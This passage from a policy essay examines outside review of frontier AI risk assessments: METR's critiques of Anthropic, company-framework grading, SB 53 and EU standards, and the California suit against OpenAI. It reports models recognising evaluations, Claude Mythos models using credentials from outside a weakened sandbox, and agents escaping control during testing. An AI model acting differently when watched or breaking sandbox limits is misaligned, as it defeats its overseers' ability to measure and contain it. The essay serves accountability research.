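The criticism about models recognizing tests also came back. METR raised it as a significant issue in October 2025 and made it part of its main disagreement with the Opus 4.6 report a few months later. By August 2026, Anthropic was listing the problem among the limitations of its own risk report. METR may have contributed to that, though many researchers were worried about the problem by then. Anthropic had not solved it, and it isn't clear that anyone knows how.

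### What the issue counts can't show

The counts in the table have the same weakness as the EPA's grades, because METR both raised the issues and decided whether Anthropic had resolved them. The counts also depend on how the reviewer groups complaints into issues. In 2025, some of the issues in the final version were new, so Anthropic had resolved more than the totals suggest.

It is also hard to know how much Anthropic would have fixed without METR. Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote its own review of each sabotage report and may have raised some of the same points.

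All three reviews are of one company that volunteered. METR has worked with several companies at once, but its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that any participant could leave silently before approving the use of its non-public information. Participants could also redact what they liked, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company that expected a bad review could therefore drop out, and the published reviews would then make the industry look better than it is.

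METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk in all three cases, though for Opus 4.6 it relied partly on the model's uneventful record in public use, as METR (2026) acknowledged in its summary of the March review. So far, review has mostly changed the reasons Anthropic gives for its conclusions. The conclusions may have been easy to agree with because the models were not yet very capable, as METR argued about Opus 4. Review would face a harder test if the reviewer thought the risk was high, the company thought it was low, and a release depended on the answer.

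Assessment also has aims beyond a better document. Ortolano and Shepherd (1995) argued that the purpose of environmental assessment is to improve decisions, and that requiring assessments can do this by changing the attitudes of senior officials and the routines of the organizations involved. Some of METR's recommendations would reduce the risk itself. METR urged Anthropic to expand its monitoring of Claude Code from 10% of activity to nearly all of it. In 2025 it proposed that Anthropic avoid unnecessary training pressure on the chain of thought, and welcomed the company's suggested steps in that direction. Changes like these could matter more than resolved issues, but the table doesn't measure them.

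### Grading companies with a checklist

Other outsiders grade what developers publish, without special access. The most detailed study of this kind is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit. It scored the frontier AI frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

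These scores are low, but the benchmark was deliberately ambitious. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion. This figure is more useful because a company can't easily call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. They graded only what companies promised in writing, so a careful company with a short document could score below a careless one with a long document. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. They also checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good, so Halden's flawed quiz could earn marks as a testing procedure.

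Graders also disagree. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20% because it looked at more than frameworks. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. This overlap shows how few people do this work.

The Future of Life Institute has graded AI companies more than once, so its results can show change over time. In its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+. The best grade was still a C+ in the next edition, for which seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators using public material and the companies' survey answers, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

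Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. But only 0.07 points had separated fourth place from sixth in December, so the order in the middle of the table already meant little.

Five of the leading companies had also published fuller frameworks, though the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) said these had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. It noted that legal deadlines in the US and EU were approaching. Those laws are at least as likely to explain the fuller frameworks as the wish for a better grade. Axios reported that the graders thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds.

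Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured this kind of weakening more systematically. Zhu collected every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. Of the changes Zhu traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. Zhu then checked whether each company's own account of a revision disclosed the material changes. On a strict reading, 64% of the changes were silent, meaning the account did not fully identify them. On a lenient reading, which counts vaguer mentions as disclosure, 30% were silent. Companies were more likely to be silent about weakening a commitment (70%) than about strengthening one (52%).

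The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, which is a little awkward because the study covers Anthropic. Zhu individually checked 244 of the 710 entries, and most of the corrections favored the companies. No second person coded the data independently. A weaker commitment may also be wiser if the original was badly designed.

Still, outsiders had been grading these frameworks for much of that period, and their grades did not stop companies from loosening the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. That effect may fade over time. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's HAI research institute, reported that developers' transparency about their models fell in 2025 after improving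 the year before.

Checklists can be written to come closer to measuring adequacy. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state whether a score on each test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For full credit, they must give the scores that would count as strong evidence and say whether they chose them before running the test. Under this standard, Halden would have had to explain why a low score on its quiz ruled out dangerous knowledge, and someone there might then have noticed the refusals.

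### Useful criticism without a regulator

Public self-assessment has also produced some good criticism. The best example is the staff survey on Opus 4.6. Anthropic's risk report gave only the final tally, but its system card disclosed the five higher first answers, including two from people who thought the model could already do the job. Because Anthropic had published this inconvenient detail, anyone could compare the two documents and see, without a regulator, that the risk report's summary was too simple.

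But the miscounted answer became known only because Anthropic told METR about it in private correspondence. Public readers are good at testing an argument for consistency, but they can't find errors in records they have never seen.

Anthropic has also corrected one of its own assessments. In its August 2026 risk report, it disclosed that its biological weapons filters had been off on the platforms where contractors chat with its models to provide feedback. This affected 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic thought this was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk. Its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", however, and it changed that month's rating from very low to low.

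METR's review of the February report had not covered the sections on weapons, where the problem lay. Even if it had, the problem would probably have been easy to miss, because checking a report claim by claim exposes weak claims but not dangers the author never thought of. Anthropic drew much the same lesson and said it was now more likely that similar problems existed that it did not know about. It learned of a separate failure on the same platforms from an outside tip.

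Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticized the August report for covering events only up to 15 July, a gap that seemed long at the current pace of development. Mowshowitz also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, had not used its authority to request an external review. METR reviewed two parts of the report anyway, by agreement with the company. Both of Mowshowitz's criticisms are fair, and anyone could make them from the public text.

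### Longer documents and later answers

The main argument against outside review is that it takes time and money and leads authors to protect themselves. In its study of NEPA's effectiveness, the Council on Environmental Quality found that agencies sometimes consulted others only after they had effectively decided. Those consulted felt ignored and opposed even worthwhile projects. Agencies could then try to write "litigation-proof" documents, which took longer and cost more but were not necessarily better.

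This is a danger for AI, where developers' lawyers already have reasons to prefer vague system cards. But late consultation and the fear of lawsuits caused much of the trouble the Council described, which is a better reason to involve reviewers early than to leave them out.

It is hard to say how much delay outside review adds. The forum essay *Why did NEPA peak in 2016* reports that the number of final environmental impact statements fell from 197 in 2012 to 83 in 2022, and that agencies were also finishing them faster. All of the time saved came between the announcement of a project and the publication of the draft, before the EPA comments. The saving may not be real, since agencies may be announcing projects later, after doing more of the work. These figures can't show whether the EPA's reviews slowed agencies down.

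METR's 2025 review took about ten weeks from the first shared draft to publication, its Opus 4.6 sabotage review about four, and its review of the automated research section about nine. When the last of these appeared in May 2026, METR had to explain that its conclusions did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model. Anthropic releases models so often that a nine-week review begun at one model's release may not be published until a newer model is out.

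A shorter review would leave even less time for new experiments, where the 2026 reviews had the least effect. Reviewers could instead spend more time on methods that a developer reuses. If METR's objections to the staff survey lead to a better survey, every later assessment that uses it will improve. The embedded teams at Anthropic and OpenAI could now try this.

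## What standard an assessment is judged against

METR's reviewers could criticize Anthropic's staff survey based on their own idea of good evidence, but an official who wants to fine a company must be able to say which rule it broke. California and New York use one kind of standard, the EU uses another, and the EPA used a third.

### Three yardsticks

Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, an assessment is judged against the developer's own framework, and the Attorney General can sue a company that doesn't follow it.

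The EU's Code of Practice combines the company's own criteria with an outside standard. For each systemic risk, signatories must define measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and explain which they would accept. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Signatories must also leave a safety margin and may go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. METR (2025) wrote an example framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the code's safety chapter. The framework treats deciding whether to accept a risk as a separate step after identifying and analyzing it.

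The company chooses these criteria, much as it would in California, but has to justify them to the AI Office. The AI Act and the code set the rest of the standard. Article 55 of the Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, which the code defines as going beyond the industry's accepted practice.

The EPA's adequacy categories measured whether a draft environmental impact statement had enough information for reviewers to judge the project's impact, not whether the agency had kept its promises. An agency could therefore follow its own procedures perfectly and still get a 3 ("inadequate").

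If Halden's framework promises to give its flawed quiz, giving the quiz is enough to pass in California. The AI Office could object that no competent evaluator counts refusals as wrong answers. An EPA-style reviewer would object that the score shows almost nothing about the danger, even if other companies make the same mistake.

The AI Office could find the state of the art on handling refusals in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI explains there that it counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so that they can't hide an ability. Refusals can affect scores a lot. GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 30% of the questions on one biology test, which OpenAI thinks explains an apparent dip in its score.

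### The trouble with promises

If a company can be sued only for breaking its own promises, it has a reason to promise less and word its promises loosely. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, has collected several examples. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model, but because the limit was a number, anyone could see that the score was above it.

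Google had made a vaguer promise to run new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later that it had run additional ones. A jump of that size looks material by any ordinary reading, but Google could dispute what the word means.

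Companies can also keep their ambitious promises out of the legally binding document. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, one of the accusers, describes this document as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached. If Gallagher is right, an auditor who checked Anthropic against the compliance framework would learn very little.

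Strict promises can also put pressure on a developer to reach a particular finding. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities. A model that crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable calls, but in February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause. Any standard under which one finding has serious consequences for the developer will create this pressure, including a standard written by a regulator. The EPA's adequacy scale largely avoided the problem because reporting bad news did not lower an agency's rating.

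### Would fixed standards be worse?

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, says it is arguably a strength that SB 53 does not prescribe methods, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. OpenAI's changes to its cybersecurity tests support this. The company introduced one of its three main tests in April 2025, revised another that July to remove tasks that had become trivial, and expanded the first in later releases. It also warns that a model could pass all three and still be unable to carry out a real attack on a well-defended target.

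But this is an argument against fixing the method, and neither the EU nor the EPA did that. "State of the art" changes as tests improve, and "enough information to judge" doesn't specify a test. Lawmakers could also set some reporting rules without fixing the method. They could require companies to count refusals as successes, or to state before a test which score would change their conclusion, as the STREAM standard asks for chemical and biological tests. Both rules would probably still make sense for new kinds of models.

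Flexible standards also have weaknesses. A handful of companies build these models, so they largely decide what the state of the art is, and it can get worse. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems may become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after an incident. If that happens, a company could use the best test available and still lack good evidence for its conclusion. The EPA's question would reveal this problem, but a standard based only on the state of the art would not.

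The EPA's question, by contrast, gives reviewers the discretion that worried the energy analyst in the Keystone XL case. That discretion is tolerable when the reviewer can only publish a letter, but it would be much less so as the basis for a large fine.

Someone other than the companies or the legislature could write the standards. Gallagher points to financial auditing, where a nonprofit board writes the accounting rules under the oversight of a federal regulator. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out the methods. This would stop companies from setting the standards they are judged against, but it would not make the methods any more mature, so Cotra's objection to AI "auditing" applies here too.

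### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but applied the classification as a precaution because the model had passed the thresholds on all three cybersecurity tests.

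The Midas Project soon alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore the law. The framework requires special safeguards to prevent a model with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have these in place before the release. OpenAI wrote at the start of the system card that it was activating the associated safeguards, but Gallagher reports that on page 29 it acknowledged its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

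OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework and that the extra safeguards were required only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the system card. OpenAI had concluded from proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this.

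Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, thought the wording was clear. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agreed. The Midas Project also argued that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

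I would put most weight on that last point.

OpenAI announced its interpretation of the rule in the same document in which it reported that the model had passed, so outsiders could not tell whether it had settled on that interpretation before it knew the result. But a company that follows a badly worded rule in good faith has not clearly broken it, and no earlier model had reached "High" in cybersecurity, so there was no previous case to show how OpenAI normally applied the rule.

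OpenAI also treated its two uncertainties differently. It assumed the model had high cybersecurity ability because it couldn't rule that out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it couldn't measure that directly. OpenAI could defend this by noting that the cybersecurity tests had crossed their thresholds and the autonomy tests had not. Still, the exemption from the extra safeguards depended on the ability OpenAI was least able to measure.

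Even a clear win for the state would have shown little about safety. Because SB 53 lets developers rewrite their frameworks, OpenAI could have deleted the disputed requirement in January and released the same model with the same safeguards. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, made a similar point when he called the potential violation embarrassing because the law requires so little.

The meaning of "in conjunction with" would matter less under the other two standards. The AI Office, which did not yet have its enforcement powers in February, could have asked how a company can base a safeguard on long-range autonomy when the code requires measurable tiers. An EPA-style reviewer would have asked whether the proxy tests were good enough for a reader to conclude that the model could not work alone for long, which is a more useful question than what the phrase means.

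### What the Attorney General has done since

In February, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

The Midas Project made a simpler allegation in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet SB 53's requirements. In the framework, OpenAI committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such tiers.

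OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It told Forlini that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices met regulatory requirements. OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But the Midas Project says that framework includes no assessment of loss of control, the danger that the July attack on Hugging Face had just illustrated.

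This allegation looks stronger than the first because it doesn't depend on a disputed phrase. OpenAI could still argue that it had assigned the tiers internally, which an outsider couldn't check.

Bonta's public actions have concerned the escaped agents. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that his office opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) adds that the office was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly. SB 53 gives officials no right to demand documents, so the subpoena presumably relied on the Attorney General's general power to investigate.

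Bonta sued on 16 November. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still come into the case because the Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that break other laws.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". But a nuisance claim mostly concerns the danger to the public, so a company can't escape it by writing a framework that promises little. However, a court applies this standard after the harm, and a developer can't easily tell beforehand what it requires.

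In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, Barmann (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint, however, alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, though the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these allegations yet. If they are accurate, a subpoena alone doesn't get officials the records they would need to judge an assessment.

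The suit is about escapes during testing, so it is unlikely to settle whether OpenAI broke its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

### An illustration: Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. Anthropic tested the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Claude Mythos 5, the cybersecurity news site Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

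Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict.

The UK AI Security Institute found that the model considered that it might be in an evaluation 96% of the time. That figure comes from a different test, but suppose it also applied in Anthropic's sandbox. The model would then have been unsuspecting in only 4% of scenarios. If all the bad behavior happened in those scenarios, the model would have misbehaved in about 78% of them (3.1 divided by 4), and if none of it did, the rate would be zero. The overall rate of 3.1% is consistent with both cases, so a reviewer would need separate rates for the scenarios in which the model voiced suspicion and those in which it did not. Even those rates would be imperfect, because a model can suspect a test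 without writing it down.

The rating is also hard to connect to the figures. Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5 as "very low", after correcting a summary that had mistakenly called it "low", and later rated Mythos 5.1 as "low". Yet Mythos 5 broke out of the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 3.1%. The higher risk rating for Mythos 5.1 isn't necessarily a mistake, since Anthropic may have learned that it knew less than it thought. But readers can't tell what sandbox result would have changed the rating.

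The table illustrates what five reviewers could do with this assessment under their own rules. It does not describe reviews that any of them has carried out.

| Reviewer | What it could ask for | What it could decide | What it could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA-style reviewer | The separate rates, and the result that would have changed the rating, but it could not insist | One grade for the risk and another for the evidence | Both grades and its reasons |
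| AI Office | Transcripts, test records and, where the act allows, access to the model | Whether Anthropic met its duties; the Commission could then impose measures or a fine | A redacted summary, if it chose to |
| Cal OES | Nothing beyond the summaries of risk from internal use | Nothing about adequacy | Anonymized information about incidents |
| DIGIT | The same kind of summaries from January 2027, and perhaps more if it wrote a new rule | Whether Anthropic had filed what it had to | Findings relevant to safety in its annual reports |
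| Illinois auditor | Records covered by the act's access rules, from 2028 | Whether Anthropic had complied with the act and its own framework | Audit results, under the act's publication rules |

An EPA-style reviewer would probably give the evidence a 2 if Anthropic had not published the separate rates. A 3 would seem harsh, because Anthropic itself disclosed the problem with test recognition. The risk could still get a favorable grade. Readers would then see that the reviewer had no strong objection to the model but found the evidence insufficient, which is roughly what METR concluded about Opus 4.6.

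The AI Office could get the transcripts and calculate the separate rates itself. It would then have to decide whether Anthropic's test was state of the art, and Anthropic could reasonably answer that nobody has a test that Mythos 5.2 reliably fails to recognize. The Office might do better with access to the model's internal workings, because researchers can sometimes suppress a model's awareness of a test by altering its internal activity. The implementing regulation allows the Commission to request this access, but the public might never learn the result.

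California's Attorney General could sue if "low" were a misleading statement, but Anthropic would have a good defense because it published the figures and warned readers about test recognition. DIGIT had no powers over the release because the RAISE Act was not yet in force. It could try to use its rulemaking power to require developers to report how often a model recognized a test. That would improve the summaries without dictating which test to run.

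An Illinois auditor could confirm that Anthropic ran the sandbox test and followed its own procedure for choosing the rating. The auditor wouldn't need to ask about the 96% to do this unless Anthropic's framework mentioned test recognition. If the act requires an audit of the models' safety, as Morrison Foerster's description suggests, the auditor would have more reason to ask. The first audits are due in 2028, and at its recent pace Anthropic will have replaced Mythos 5.2 several times by then.
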